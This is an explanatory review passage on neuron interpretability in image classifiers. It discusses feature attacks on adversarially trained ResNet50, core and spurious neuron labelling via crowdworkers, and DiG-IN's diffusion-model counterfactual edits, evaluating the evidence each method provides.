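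The argument has a gap, because the adversary attacks the classification loss and not the individual neurons. A neuron could still respond strongly to a faint pattern if its class weights are small, or if other neurons cancel its effect on the scores. The protection is also incomplete. On ordinary ImageNet test photographs, Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet50 was right 57.90% of the time, compared with 76.13% for a standard one. Under attack with a radius of 3, these figures fell to 35.16% and 0.13%, so the attack still makes the robust network misclassify about two in five of the photographs it would otherwise get right.

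### Purified neurons or different ones

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer a theory of what adversarial training removes. In their model, an image is a sum of a few patterns from a long list, plus noise, and its label depends on which patterns occur and with what sign. They prove that ordinary training gives many neurons of a two-layer ReLU network weights of roughly this form:

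w ≈ M_j + (k/d) · Σ ± M_j′

M_j is the pattern the neuron mainly responds to, d is the number of patterns on the list, and k is the number that occur in a typical image. The sum runs over all the other patterns, and Allen-Zhu and Li call this part of the weights a dense mixture.

In an invented case with 10,000 patterns, of which 25 occur in any one image, each pattern has a weight of 0.0025 in the mixture. The roughly 25 patterns in an ordinary image contribute with mixed signs, so they largely cancel. An adversary can add a small amount of all 10,000 patterns at once, with signs chosen so that nothing cancels. The mixture then responds √10,000, or 100, times as strongly as it does to an ordinary change of the same length. In the linear argument about pixels, a small change along the gradient has a larger effect than a random one by the same kind of square-root factor.

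The dense mixture builds up because a trace of every pattern correlates with the label on average, and gradient descent keeps adding these traces. Natural images barely excite the mixture, so ordinary training doesn't remove it. Adversarial images do excite it, and training on them removes it while leaving M_j almost unchanged. In this model, the mixture's only real effect is to create adversarial artifacts. If ResNet50 behaved the same way, a robust neuron would be a standard neuron with the artifacts removed.

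Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of this in real networks, on the small CIFAR-10 images. They continued training ordinary networks on adversarial images, and most neurons' weights kept nearly the same direction. In a 34-layer ResNet, synthesised images for some deep neurons changed from a car overlaid with clutter to a cleaner car. But they describe their work as provisional, since photographs have much richer structure than their theoretical model assumes and the proofs cover only two-layer networks.

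In the invented case, the whole mixture has a length of 0.0025 × √10,000 = 0.25, compared with 1 for M_j, so gradient ascent on an ordinary neuron should mostly draw M_j, with some clutter on top. But on a standard ResNet50 it mostly draws noise. Perhaps the mixtures compound from layer to layer, or perhaps something else is also involved.

The obvious candidate is Ilyas and colleagues' proposal that standard networks use faint patterns that really do predict the label. Adversarial training would then remove useful information along with the artifacts. The fall in accuracy from 76.13% to 57.90% fits this better than the idea that adversarial training removes only artifacts. It isn't decisive, because adversarial training on ImageNet is also a harder problem than standard training. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a picture of a robust neuron leaves out part of what a standard network uses.

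### The attack, step by step

The feature attack is activation maximisation with hardly anything added:

1. Choose a neuron j and a starting image x₀, usually a photograph.
2. Compute the gradient g of the neuron's activation with respect to the image.
3. Move the image a distance η in that direction: x ← x + η · g/‖g‖₂.
4. If the image is now farther than ρ from x₀, pull it back to a distance of ρ.
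5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Dividing by the gradient's length makes all steps equally long. (Engstrom and colleagues normalise the steps of the attack this way during training.) The published settings differ a good deal:

| Source | Starting images | Step η | Number of steps | Limit ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | Photographs and noise | 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
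| Singla and colleagues | The six photographs that excite the neuron most | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Singla and Feizi | The five photographs, among those the network assigns to a class, that excite the neuron most | 40 | 25 | 500 |

The limit ρ has no effect in any of these settings as long as colour values stay between 0 and 1, because two such images can differ by at most √150,528, or about 388. The number and length of the steps therefore determine how far the image moves. A single step of 40 is more than 13 times the radius of 3 used in training.

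The training objective concerns only small changes, and the attack makes large ones, so the objective doesn't guarantee that the attack's changes will be meaningful. Engstrom and colleagues observed that the benefit extends to large changes, but they didn't derive this.

The attack on a given neuron kept producing the same recognisable thing, whether it started from different photographs or from noise. For two neurons picked at random, the researchers also showed the test photographs that excite the neuron most, and the same thing appeared there. Agreement between starting points is weak evidence by itself that the neuron detects that thing. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the adversarial direction is the same for every image up to the sign of its label, even across separately trained networks, so an artifact could recur just as reliably. The match with photographs is stronger evidence because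 it links the picture to the neuron's response to natural images, but it rests on a few examples and the researchers' own visual judgement.

In a further, quantitative experiment, Engstrom and colleagues, like Ilyas and colleagues, changed one image to bring its 2,048 activations close to those of another. With a standard network, the image again barely had to change. With a robust network, they couldn't get close until they allowed changes much larger than the training radius, and the image then came to resemble the other one. This is good evidence that small artifacts can't set a robust network's whole layer to arbitrary activations. It is weaker evidence about single neurons, because matching 2,048 activations at once is much harder than raising one. A more direct test for single neurons would be to measure how far each one's activation can rise within a radius of 3, in a standard and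 in a robust network.

Most of these results come from a reduced ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". The robust network for this dataset withstood attack on 81.91% of test images, compared with 35.16% for the full ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the visualisation on the full dataset and reported nearly identical results.

They also argue that their pictures are more faithful than regularised ones because only the network shapes them. This is true of the optimisation, but adversarial training is itself a prior, as they acknowledge in their paper's title, and it acts on the network instead of the picture. The pictures may be faithful to the robust network but misleading about a standard one.

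### What the attack adds to a heatmap

In Singla and Feizi's example of the cougar and the wires, the heatmap covered both, and only the feature attack pointed to the wires.

Singla and colleagues describe a feature whose heatmaps were inconsistent across several photographs of monkeys, highlighting the body in one, the tail in another and the face in a third. The attack amplified limbs and tails against a green background in every photograph, which suggested a single interpretation of the feature.

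In both cases the attack shows what change to the image raises the activation, which is more useful than only showing where the activation comes from. It is better evidence that wires raise the activation than that the cougar does not. Thickening a wire may take a smaller change in pixels than drawing more cougar, or the cougar might already be contributing as much as it can. To rule out these explanations, one would paint over the wires, leave the cougar, and see whether the activation disappears.

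### Labelling neurons as core or spurious

Singla and Feizi studied how often a classifier relies on things that merely accompany an object. For a given class, they call a neuron core if it responds to part of the object and spurious if it responds to something else, such as the water around a duck. A neuron's label depends on the class, since one that responds to water would be core for a class such as "lakeside".

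Singla and Feizi used a ResNet50 trained against adversarial perturbations of radius 3. For each of 232 classes, they ranked the neurons by mean activation times the neuron's weight for that class and kept the top five, which gave 1,160 class-neuron pairs. They chose the classes because a standard or a robust ResNet50 did especially well or especially badly on them, so the classes are not a random sample.

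Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each pair. They saw the five photographs that activate the neuron most, with their heatmaps and feature attacks, next to a description of the class and three example photographs. They said whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers chose a separate object or the background, the pair counted as spurious.

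Singla and Feizi's early wording defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the label. Workers then called limbs spurious for dogs, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. The final wording asked whether the feature is part of the object.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious. The ranking uses the robust network's own weights, so the network relies on these neurons. Training against small perturbations evidently doesn't stop a network from using the background. This is unsurprising, since changes limited to a radius of 3 are too small to replace a background such as a lake.

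Next they tested whether a judgement based on five photographs holds for a larger set. For each of the 160 spurious pairs, they took the 65 photographs that most activate the neuron, out of about 1,300 training photographs of the class. Workers compared the five with the highest activations among the 65 to the five with the lowest, using heatmaps but not feature attacks. For 152 of the 160 pairs (95%), most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both groups.

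This 95% is often the figure that matters to people using the dataset, but it covers less than it may seem to. Singla and Feizi did not run the check on the 1,000 core pairs. Workers looked at only the two ends of each set of 65 photographs, so the result for the middle is inferred, though the inference is reasonable. All 65 photographs in a set also show the same class, so the result doesn't establish that a neuron responds to the same thing in other classes.

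### How much the workers used the attacks

None of these results measures what the feature attack conveys by itself, because the workers who applied the labels saw photographs, heatmaps and attacks together. Their instructions were to rely on the heatmap and use the attack only when the highlighted region covered several objects. The workers gave 5,800 answers, five for each of 1,160 pairs. In the workers' written reasons for those answers, Singla and Feizi counted more than 1,200 uses of "highlighted", the study's word for the heatmaps, and 29 of "amplified", its word for the attacks.

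In the earlier study, Singla and colleagues asked workers which view helped most. Out of 5,971 answers, 43.18% named the heatmap, 17.67% the attack and 32.14% both. So workers found the attack of some use in about half the answers, which is more than the counts of "amplified" would suggest. These are opinions, though. Neither study removed the attacks for some workers to see whether their descriptions got worse, or tested whether a description predicts the neuron's activation on new photographs.

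The descriptions give some reason for caution. For a "scuba diver" neuron that workers rated as easy to describe, five sample descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". For a "great white shark" neuron that workers found difficult, one answer was "Psychedelic colors", which sounds more like a description of the attack images than of a shark photograph.

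Singla and colleagues also interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, each of whom looked at two sets of neurons. Ten could describe the neurons in both sets. The other four each had trouble with one set, in some cases because a neuron seemed to represent two or more things, such as sky and wires. Another participant noticed that the network used the same neurons for zebra patterns and spatulas. Adversarial training evidently makes neurons easier to visualise but doesn't guarantee that each one detects a single thing. An attack that starts from an image of a zebra may therefore never show that a neuron also detects spatulas.

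To compare the robust network with standard networks, they took the five classes on which a standard ResNet50 made the most errors and visualised one neuron per class in each network. They found the robust network's pictures much easier to interpret, but this too was their own impression, and they called for a proper study with people.

### The neurons of a different network

The most serious limit is that all these pictures show neurons of a robust ResNet50, while most people use and want to understand a standard one. The two networks have the same architecture, but neuron 925 in one has no particular relation to neuron 925 in the other. As Allen-Zhu and Li note, adversarial training usually begins from random weights, so a robust neuron normally didn't start out as a standard neuron.

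Singla and colleagues accept this and suggest treating the robust neurons as attributes of the data, somewhat like automatic captions. Their method, Barlow, searches for robust neurons whose activation correlates with another network's errors. A standard ResNet50 misclassified 30.85% of the training photographs of purses. The error rate was 41.79% among the purse photographs that barely activated a robust neuron for buckles. This is useful to know about the standard network, whether or not it has a buckle neuron. But it is a correlation, and purses without buckles may differ from other purses in many ways.

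Their figures suggest that robust neurons describe a robust network better than a standard one. For each class, they looked for a threshold on a single neuron that would pick out a group of photographs with an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the class average. The group also had to contain at least a fifth of the class's errors. They found such a threshold for 97.7% of classes when the errors came from a robust ResNet50, and for 59.6% when the errors came from a standard one. The robust network makes more errors, which could explain part of the gap. However, it still had the advantage on a related measure when the two networks' error rates were similar.

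Singla and Feizi go further and intervene on the image. They use the robust neuron's heatmap as a mask m, with values from 0 to 1, and add random noise z wherever the mask is high:

x + σ · (z ⊙ m)

They then measure how much a standard network's accuracy falls on the neuron's 65 photographs. They use noise rather than blacking out the region because a black patch is unlike anything in the training data, and accuracy might drop for that reason alone.

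The main example is the class "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet50 classified 95.5% of the drake training photographs correctly. Adding noise (σ = 0.25) to the regions of two spurious neurons, which detect things such as water, cut accuracy by 41.5 and 46.2 percentage points. Noise in the regions of three core neurons, which detect things such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise in some spurious region cut accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some core region.

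The comparison isn't quite fair, because water fills more of a picture than a duck's head and so receives more noise. Singla and Feizi therefore raised σ for the core regions until the total amount of noise was about equal. For the drake, the damage from core regions rose to between 7.7 and 16.9 points, still well below that from the water. For some other classes the order reversed. For the jacamar, a tropical bird, the damage was 38.5 points from the core region and 21.5 from the spurious one. For the coucal, another bird, the figures were 41.5 and 27.7. Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar after matching, which overstates the similarity for these two classes.

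Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the object and its surroundings. But noise may also disrupt a standard network even in regions that don't matter to the classification. A control with the same amount of noise in a region that no important neuron responds to would help tell these explanations apart.

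At least for the drake, the standard ResNet50 very likely depends on something in the water. This doesn't show that it has a neuron that responds to water, because the mask only marks a region. The network may respond to something else in that region, such as a faint texture that adversarial training would have made the robust network insensitive to.

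## DiG-IN: editing images with a diffusion model to raise or lower a neuron

Adding noise to the water around a duck can show that a classifier depends on something in that region, but not which feature it depends on. A more informative experiment would keep the duck, redraw its surroundings and measure the neuron's activation. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) does this with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. The method searches for inputs to Stable Diffusion that produce a picture with a high or low activation for a chosen neuron. It can create a new picture or edit a photograph. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein tried the edits on ResNet50 neurons that Singla and Feizi's workers had labelled as core or spurious.

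### How Stable Diffusion makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it works mostly in a compressed space instead of on pixels. An encoder E compresses a picture into an array of numbers called a latent, and a decoder D turns a latent back into a picture. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, while its latent normally has 16,384 numbers.

A second network, the denoiser, is trained to find the noise in a noisy latent. The training program takes the latent z_0 of a real picture and mixes it with random noise ε:

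z_t = √α_t · z_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The number α_t shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases, so the last mixture, z_T, is practically pure noise. The denoiser predicts ε from the mixture, its step number t and a description of the picture.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from random noise z_T and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. DiG-IN uses a rule called DDIM for this, which adds no new randomness along the way. With ε̂ for the predicted noise, each step is

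z_(t−1) = √α_(t−1) · (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t + √(1 − α_(t−1)) · ε̂

The fraction is the current estimate of the clean latent, found by solving the first equation for z_0. The rule then mixes that estimate with a smaller amount of the same predicted noise. In an invented example, a single number in the latent has z_t = 1 and ε̂ = 0.5, with α_t = 0.25 and α_(t−1) = 0.36. The estimate of its clean value is (1 − 0.87 × 0.5) / 0.5, or about 1.13, and its new value is 0.6 × 1.13 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 1.08. The next step predicts the noise again from the new latent.

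The written description enters through the predicted noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into an array of vectors C, and turns an empty prompt into another array ∅, the null text. The denoiser makes one prediction with each, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̂ = ε(z_t, C) + w · (ε(z_t, C) − ε(z_t, ∅))

DiG-IN sets w to 3. Once z_T, C and ∅ are fixed, so is the picture.

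### Searching the generator's inputs

This makes the whole generator one long differentiable function, and a program can calculate how a neuron's activation would change with each of its inputs. Augustin and colleagues give every denoising step its own text vectors C_t and null-text vectors ∅_t and optimise all of them together with the starting noise:

maximise a_n( D( z_0( z_T, C_1, …, C_T, ∅_1, …, ∅_T ) ) )

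Here a_n is the activation of neuron n. In each round, the program runs all the denoising steps, decodes the picture and feeds it to the classifier. It then passes the gradient back through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step to the inputs, which an optimiser adjusts. The weights of the classifier and the generator never change. Keeping every intermediate result would take too much memory, so the program discards many and recomputes them when needed.

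Optimising the text vectors makes it possible to search without already knowing what the neuron detects. Someone writing prompts by hand, and measuring which of the resulting pictures excite the neuron, would need that knowledge to write the right prompt. The optimised vectors also don't have to match any words, so the search can reach pictures that are hard to describe.

### Four kinds of water

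Augustin and colleagues built pictures from scratch for neurons in the last layer before the class scores of SE-ResNet-D 152, a 152-layer relative of ResNet50. For each neuron, CogAgent, a model that answers questions about images, lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the neuron most. Stable Diffusion then draws eight pictures of each object, and the search starts from the prompt whose pictures activate the neuron most on average.

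Four of the neurons responded to water, but the optimised pictures showed a different kind for each. Mean activations were between 12.66 and 18.21 where picture and neuron matched, and at most 2.67 where they didn't. Another group of four neurons responded to reddish sand, one of them to piles of it and another to larger chunks. A third group responded to leaves, one neuron to yellow leaves on the ground and another to green leaves in bushes.

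These descriptions rest on what people see in the pictures, since the activations alone don't establish them. A picture of static optimised for neuron 319 would also activate it, and would probably have little effect on the other three neurons, because the search raises only neuron 319's activation. One could test the descriptions by collecting photographs of the different kinds of water and measuring whether each neuron activates most strongly on the kind it is said to detect.

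For neurons 494 and 798, CogAgent's best word was simply "water". The pictures that this prompt produced had low activations until the search began:

| | Neuron 494 | Neuron 798 |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the prompt "water" | 0.02 and 2.12 | 0.81 and 0.35 |
| Training photographs that excite the neuron most | 7.95 and 7.24 | 5.84 and 5.31 |
| Pictures after optimisation | 17.61 and 16.42 | 10.66 and 12.83 |

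Augustin and colleagues infer that the neurons are too specialised for a general word, and that optimisation finds the right kind of water. This is plausible, since the photographs also activate the neurons far more than pictures generated from the prompt alone. But it doesn't explain why the optimised pictures have about twice the activation of the best photographs. For 16 other neurons, too, the average activation of the generated pictures exceeded the highest activation on any training photograph, by 3% to 109%.

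The excess could simply come from the feature filling more of the frame, since the neuron averages its map over the whole picture. In the street scene described earlier, filling all 49 positions would raise the activation from 0.8 to 9.8. This explanation is less convincing for water, because many photographs show little else. The excess could also come from patterns that nobody notices in the picture. Comparing the maps would help to distinguish these causes, since a feature that fills the frame would activate more positions, while an artifact could push individual positions above anything found in photographs.

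The method also shows only one thing per neuron, as Augustin and colleagues acknowledge. It starts from the single object that activates the neuron most, so if a neuron responds to both wires and zebra stripes, the picture will probably contain only one of them.

### Keeping the crab and changing the sand

The second use of DiG-IN starts from a photograph and produces what Augustin and colleagues call a neuron counterfactual. This is a version of the photograph that excites the neuron more or less while a chosen object stays the same. It takes four steps:

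1. A captioning model describes the photograph, naming the object and its background.
2. A procedure called null-text inversion finds starting noise and null-text vectors from which Stable Diffusion reproduces the photograph almost exactly.
3. Attention maps inside the denoiser, which link words in the caption to places in the picture, locate the object roughly. A separate segmentation model then draws its outline.
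4. The search raises or lowers the neuron, with a penalty for changes inside the outline.

With x₀ for the photograph, x for the edited picture, z_0 for its latent and S for a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the version that raises the neuron maximises

a_n(x) − 25 · ‖S_latent ⊙ (z_0 − E(x₀))‖² − 250 · ‖S ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²

The second term compares latents, using a shrunken mask, and the third compares pixels. Changes to the background cost nothing. (When they edit a picture to change its class instead, they reverse the mask, so that the background stays and the object can change.)

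The clearest example is neuron 870, which Singla and Feizi's workers labelled as spurious for the class "fiddler crab". Raising its activation made the sand around the crab more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. Changing neuron 565 had the same effect on the dry grass in images of the class "prairie chicken". The table gives the activation for two photographs of each animal, with the classifier's confidence in the class in brackets. The last column shows results from the feature attack, which changes pixels directly.

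| Photograph | Original | Neuron lowered | Neuron raised | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crab 1 | 2.24 (93%) | 0.02 (4%) | 5.74 (99%) | 9.76 (0%) |
| Crab 2 | 1.31 (86%) | 0.17 (16%) | 3.10 (95%) | 10.06 (0%) |
| Prairie chicken 1 | 3.23 (87%) | 0.08 (1%) | 5.88 (97%) | 14.07 (62%) |
| Prairie chicken 2 | 3.28 (57%) | 0.32 (0%) | 6.78 (80%) | 14.51 (80%) |

Raising and lowering the neuron gives stronger evidence than a picture that only excites it. If Stable Diffusion had added sand only because crabs usually sit on sand, the sand should not disappear when the search lowers the neuron. The pattern is hard to explain unless sand, or something that comes with it, affects neuron 870. In all six crab photographs that Augustin and colleagues show, the classifier was at least 86% confident at the start, and lowering the neuron cut this to 34% or less.

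The loss of confidence probably doesn't come from neuron 870 alone. If only one neuron changes, the log-odds of the class change by the size of that change times the neuron's relative weight, which is its weight for the class relative to its weights for rival classes. For the first crab, lowering the neuron by 2.22 takes the confidence from 93% to 4%, a fall of about 5.8 in log-odds. This would require a relative weight of about 2.6 if no other neuron changed. Raising the neuron by 3.50 takes the confidence from 93% to 99%, which would require a relative weight of only about 0.6. The relative weight can vary somewhat as the main rival classes change, but such a large gap suggests that other neurons changed as well.

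This is to be expected, since removing sand from a picture affects every neuron that responds to sand. To measure neuron 870's own contribution, one would set it to zero, leave the photograph unchanged and recompute the class scores.

For other neurons the link with confidence was weaker. Neuron 1772 is labelled as spurious for gondolas, yet in five of the six gondola photographs the classifier remained at least 87% confident after the edit lowered the neuron's activation. Raising neuron 595, labelled as spurious for bees, lowered the confidence in "bee" in five of six photographs, in one case from 91% to 65%. Perhaps the stronger background feature also favoured another class, or the edit damaged the bee's appearance.

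### The comparison with the feature attack

The feature attack reached higher activations than DiG-IN on all four photographs in the table. On three of them it also lowered the classifier's confidence in the class, to almost zero for both crabs. Augustin and colleagues call the attack "too extreme" because its pictures are mostly artificial patterns. They think their own pictures show more clearly what the neurons mean.

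The pictures are easier to read, but the loss of confidence is weak evidence that the attack misrepresents the neuron. Besides using a generator, DiG-IN penalises changes to the crab, while the feature attack as Singla and Feizi used it can draw over the whole picture. An edit that destroys the crab will lower the crab score even if it shows exactly what excites the neuron. DiG-IN's own edits lowered the confidence in "bee", and that doesn't make those pictures meaningless.

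The two methods also reached different activations. The attack raised neuron 870 to 9.76, more than four times its original value, while DiG-IN stopped at 5.74. A fairer comparison would give the attack the same mask and stop it at the same activation. The attack might then add more sand and leave the crab intact, since such attacks work fairly well on this network. If it still drew artificial patterns, that would be a stronger argument for using the generator.

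### Where the neuron responds

Augustin and colleagues also tested numerically whether spurious neurons respond to the background. They made counterfactuals for eight neurons, four labelled as spurious and four as core. They then used a segmentation model to outline the object in each picture and checked the results by hand. They discarded pictures in which the object had disappeared or filled the whole frame.

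Then they used HiResCAM to compute a heatmap for the neuron, and scaled it to sum to one so that they could add up the share outside the object. HiResCAM multiplies each map in a chosen layer by the gradient of the neuron's activation. In ResNet50's final feature layer, a neuron's activation is the average of one map from the last convolutional layer. When the chosen layer is that convolutional layer, the gradient is 1/49 at every position of the neuron's map and zero everywhere else, so the heatmap is the neuron's own map, up to scale.

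| Class and neuron | Label | Share of heatmap outside the object |
|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab, 870 | Spurious | 0.86 |
| American alligator, 341 | Spurious | 0.83 |
| Prairie chicken, 565 | Spurious | 0.82 |
| Great white shark, 1697 | Spurious | 0.77 |
| Fiddler crab, 952 | Core | 0.50 |
| Prairie chicken, 1297 | Core | 0.44 |
| Koala, 1571 | Core | 0.33 |
| Leonberg (a dog breed), 1065 | Core | 0.31 |

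The two groups don't overlap, but the method affects the values. Because the mask protects the object, the search has to raise the activation mostly through the background. As Augustin and colleagues point out, this increases the share of the heatmap outside the object even for core neurons. It probably explains why half the heatmap of a core crab neuron lies outside the crab, and it also makes the high values for spurious neurons less striking. The gap between the groups is more informative than the values themselves, since the mask affected both groups.

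Knowing how much of each picture is background would also help. If a crab occupies 15% of the frame, a heatmap spread evenly over the picture would put 0.85 of its total outside the crab, about the same as for neuron 870. With only eight neurons, differences in object size could explain part of the gap.

The test can't detect adversarial artifacts. If a faint pattern across the sand excited neuron 870, just as much of the heatmap would fall outside the crab as if the sand itself excited it. So the heatmaps support the workers' labels but give little evidence about whether the generated background is what excites the neuron in photographs.

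### From neurons to class-wise components

A background feature may involve several neurons at once, as the log-odds for the crab suggested. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), therefore look for combinations of neurons. For a class k, they multiply each neuron's activation by its weight for the class, which gives a list ψ_k(x) of 2,048 contributions to the score. They compute this list for every training photograph of the class and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions v_1, v_2, … in which the lists vary most. The directions are perpendicular to each other and have length one. Component l then contributes

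α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ · ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

where ψ̄_k is the average list, 1 is a list of ones, and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The second factor measures how far the photograph lies from the average in direction v_l, and the first converts that distance into points of class score.

Suppose there are only two neurons, and in one photograph they contribute 3 and 1 points more than average. Suppose also that the directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first component then contributes 1.4 × 3.0 = 4.2 points and the second 0.2 × (−1.0) = −0.2. These add up to 4 points, the same as the neurons' total. The totals always match when all the components are included, so the components fully divide up the class score. Unlike a neuron's activation, a component can be negative, and its negative values may correspond to a different feature.

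The components seem to separate some backgrounds better than single neurons do. Neuhaus and colleagues report plants for "koala", twigs for "indigo bunting" and forest for "mountain bike", none of which Singla and Feizi had found. Neuhaus and colleagues' collection of spurious features covers 100 classes, and Singla and Feizi had found no spurious features for 46 of them. Part of the difference may arise because the components in this comparison came from a different robust ResNet50. Some classes may also have been outside Singla and Feizi's original sample of 232.

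Augustin and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. The crab edits can't show this, since there is a crab in every picture, so they also raised components in photographs of other classes. Raising a component for "great white shark" changed the surface of the water in a picture of a fireboat. The component's activation rose from −2.85 to 3.38, and the confidence in "great white shark" rose from 2% to 29%, enough to make it the predicted class. The fireboat was still visible, and the picture contained nothing resembling a shark. In a picture of an American alligator, the confidence rose from 9% to 41%. The effect was larger for a "fireboat" component associated with jets of water. Raising it in a picture of a grey whale increased the confidence in "fireboat" from 0% to 97%.

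These edits are the most persuasive because people can see that the images contain no shark. They still don't show whether the score rose because of the visible foam or because of something less visible that the search added with it. They also involve a combination of neurons, so they can't show that any one neuron is a foam detector.

### What keeps the pictures from being adversarial

Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that their search resembles an adversarial attack. The search could therefore produce a realistic picture containing an artifact that nobody notices. They rely mainly on the generator to prevent this, and report that it favours meaningful changes.

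The protection can't come from having fewer numbers to adjust. They don't list the sizes, but the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version they used, normally produces 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. With 20 denoising steps, and both text and null-text vectors at every step, that makes

2 × 20 × 77 × 768 = 2,365,440

numbers. The starting noise adds 16,384, for a total of about 2.4 million. Optimising the pixels of the same picture directly would involve 786,432.

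However, all these numbers can change the picture only through the final latent, which has 16,384 values. For changes made directly to ResNet50's input, the advantage of one aligned with the gradient over a random one is a factor of 388. Working through the latent lowers this to √16,384, or 128, which is still large enough that small changes can add up.

Any protection must therefore come mostly from the denoiser, which moves latents towards those of ordinary pictures. Augustin and colleagues point out that diffusion models can clean adversarial images by adding noise and then removing it. But in DiG-IN the gradient passes through the denoiser, so the search can favour changes that survive denoising. Augustin and colleagues also cite work in which Casper and colleagues constructed perturbations by attacking an image generator's latent space, so using a generator doesn't by itself rule out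 adversarial changes.

A second defence, similar to the random crops and noise in MACO, averages the objective over 16 random crops of the image, each with faint noise added. One example used a vision transformer and a photograph of a house finch. The gradient for "goldfinch" was noisy and missed the bird when computed from the unaltered image, but averaging over 32 crops concentrated it on the bird. Moderate noise improved this further, while a large amount made the gradient too coarse to use.

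The illustration makes the method look somewhat better than the settings for the neuron counterfactuals justify, because it uses twice as many crops and, in its best version, ten times as much noise. The counterfactuals' noise, 0.005, is about one level in an ordinary image file if colour values run from 0 to 1. Noise that faint won't hide a change aligned with the gradient, and averaging over crops won't remove a pattern that works in most of them.

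The third defence is to stop early. The counterfactuals take only 20 rounds, compared with 2,560 steps in the Fourier recipe. The step sizes allow each number in the text vectors to move by about 0.2 in total, and each number in the starting noise, which has a typical size of 1, to move by about 0.02. This keeps the result close to its starting point, which is useful for an edit. But a short search can still produce an adversarial change, since a single step was enough to change a classifier's label from panda to gibbon.

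Augustin and colleagues don't measure how much each defence contributes. To test this, one could repeat the crab edits without the crops, or with ordinary pixel optimisation under the same mask. One could also replace the generated sand in a finished picture with sand from a photograph and check whether neuron 870 stays as active.

### Checks against photographs and other classifiers

DiG-IN checks some findings against photographs, though not for neurons. One experiment was a search for pictures on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. One was CLIP, which classified each picture by comparing it with the class names, and the other was ConvNeXt, a network trained on ImageNet. The search produced stone bridges that CLIP labelled "steel arch bridge" and spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon".

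Augustin and colleagues then looked for real pictures of the same things in LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned images from the web, and CLIP made the same errors on those. For the two bridges they show, CLIP's confidence in "steel arch bridge" was 98% and 99%, while ConvNeXt's was 0%. CLIP also misclassified 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. Other results were weaker. Both CLIP and ConvNeXt misclassified some real waffles, and few real pictures matched the generated ones of a bar in space, which CLIP had labelled "space bar".

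This is good evidence that DiG-IN can reveal something true about how a network treats photographs, even without adversarial training. One could test neurons the same way, for example by collecting photographs of beaches without crabs, and of crabs on rocks or grass, and seeing which excite neuron 870. For now, the best direct evidence about neurons is the agreement between the pictures and the workers' labels.

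Augustin and colleagues also edited five photographs towards another class, using each of four classifiers in turn as the guide, and measured the confidence of all four in the new class. Most edits also received high confidence from the classifiers that hadn't guided them. But when EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, guided the edit from custard apple to jackfruit, its confidence reached 81% while another transformer's was only 3%. An edit from a jeep to a Model T received 91% confidence from one ConvNeXt model but only 20% from a newer version. The guiding classifier may have detected a faint but real resemblance that the others missed, or the edit may have exploited a quirk of that classifier. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a realistic edit can depend heavily on the network that guided it.

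A user study also tested class edits. Thirty volunteers compared DiG-IN with an earlier diffusion method on 30 randomly chosen edits, after the researchers had removed cases where either method fell short of 80% confidence. The volunteers rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's pictures as realistic, against 40.4% for the earlier method, and preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of comparisons. They did not rate neuron pictures or use them to predict activations. Realism ratings are also a poor test for adversarial artifacts, because an invisible change would not affect them.

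Stable Diffusion often draws malformed hands and feet. These appear in the pictures for one neuron of SE-ResNet-D 152, and a reader could mistake them for part of what the neuron detects. Augustin and colleagues add that if Stable Diffusion can't draw something, the search may never show that a classifier responds to it. This could affect neurons that respond to odd textures or partial objects, because a realistic picture may not show what they detect.

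### Which ResNet50 the pictures describe

The crab and prairie chicken edits come from "a ResNet50 ImageNet classifier" whose weights Augustin and colleagues don't specify. But they use Singla and Feizi's neuron numbers and labels, which apply only to Singla and Feizi's own adversarially trained network.

The heatmap results support this reading. If the numbers had come from one network and the pictures from another, the labels would be unrelated to the neurons. The four neurons labelled as spurious would then have had only a 1 in 70 chance of having the four highest values, since there are 70 ways to choose four neurons out of eight. The match between neuron 870 and sand in pictures of crabs would also be a coincidence. The same group had also previously used Singla and Feizi's network for comparisons with their class-wise components. So the ResNet50 was very probably a robust one, although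 we can't be certain from the paper.

If so, the clean pictures are weaker evidence for DiG-IN's defences than they appear, because even plain gradient ascent works on a robust network. The network may contribute as much as Stable Diffusion to the clarity of the sand around the crab.

One DiG-IN experiment searched for pictures that a robust vision transformer recognised and a standard one did not. For one picture of a cabbage, the robust network's confidence rose from 57% to 82% while the standard network's fell from 95% to 0%. The search kept the cabbage's shape but smoothed away most of its texture, until it looked like a cartoon. The standard network evidently needed texture that the robust one did not, so a picture that activates a neuron in a robust network may lack what a neuron in a standard network responds to.

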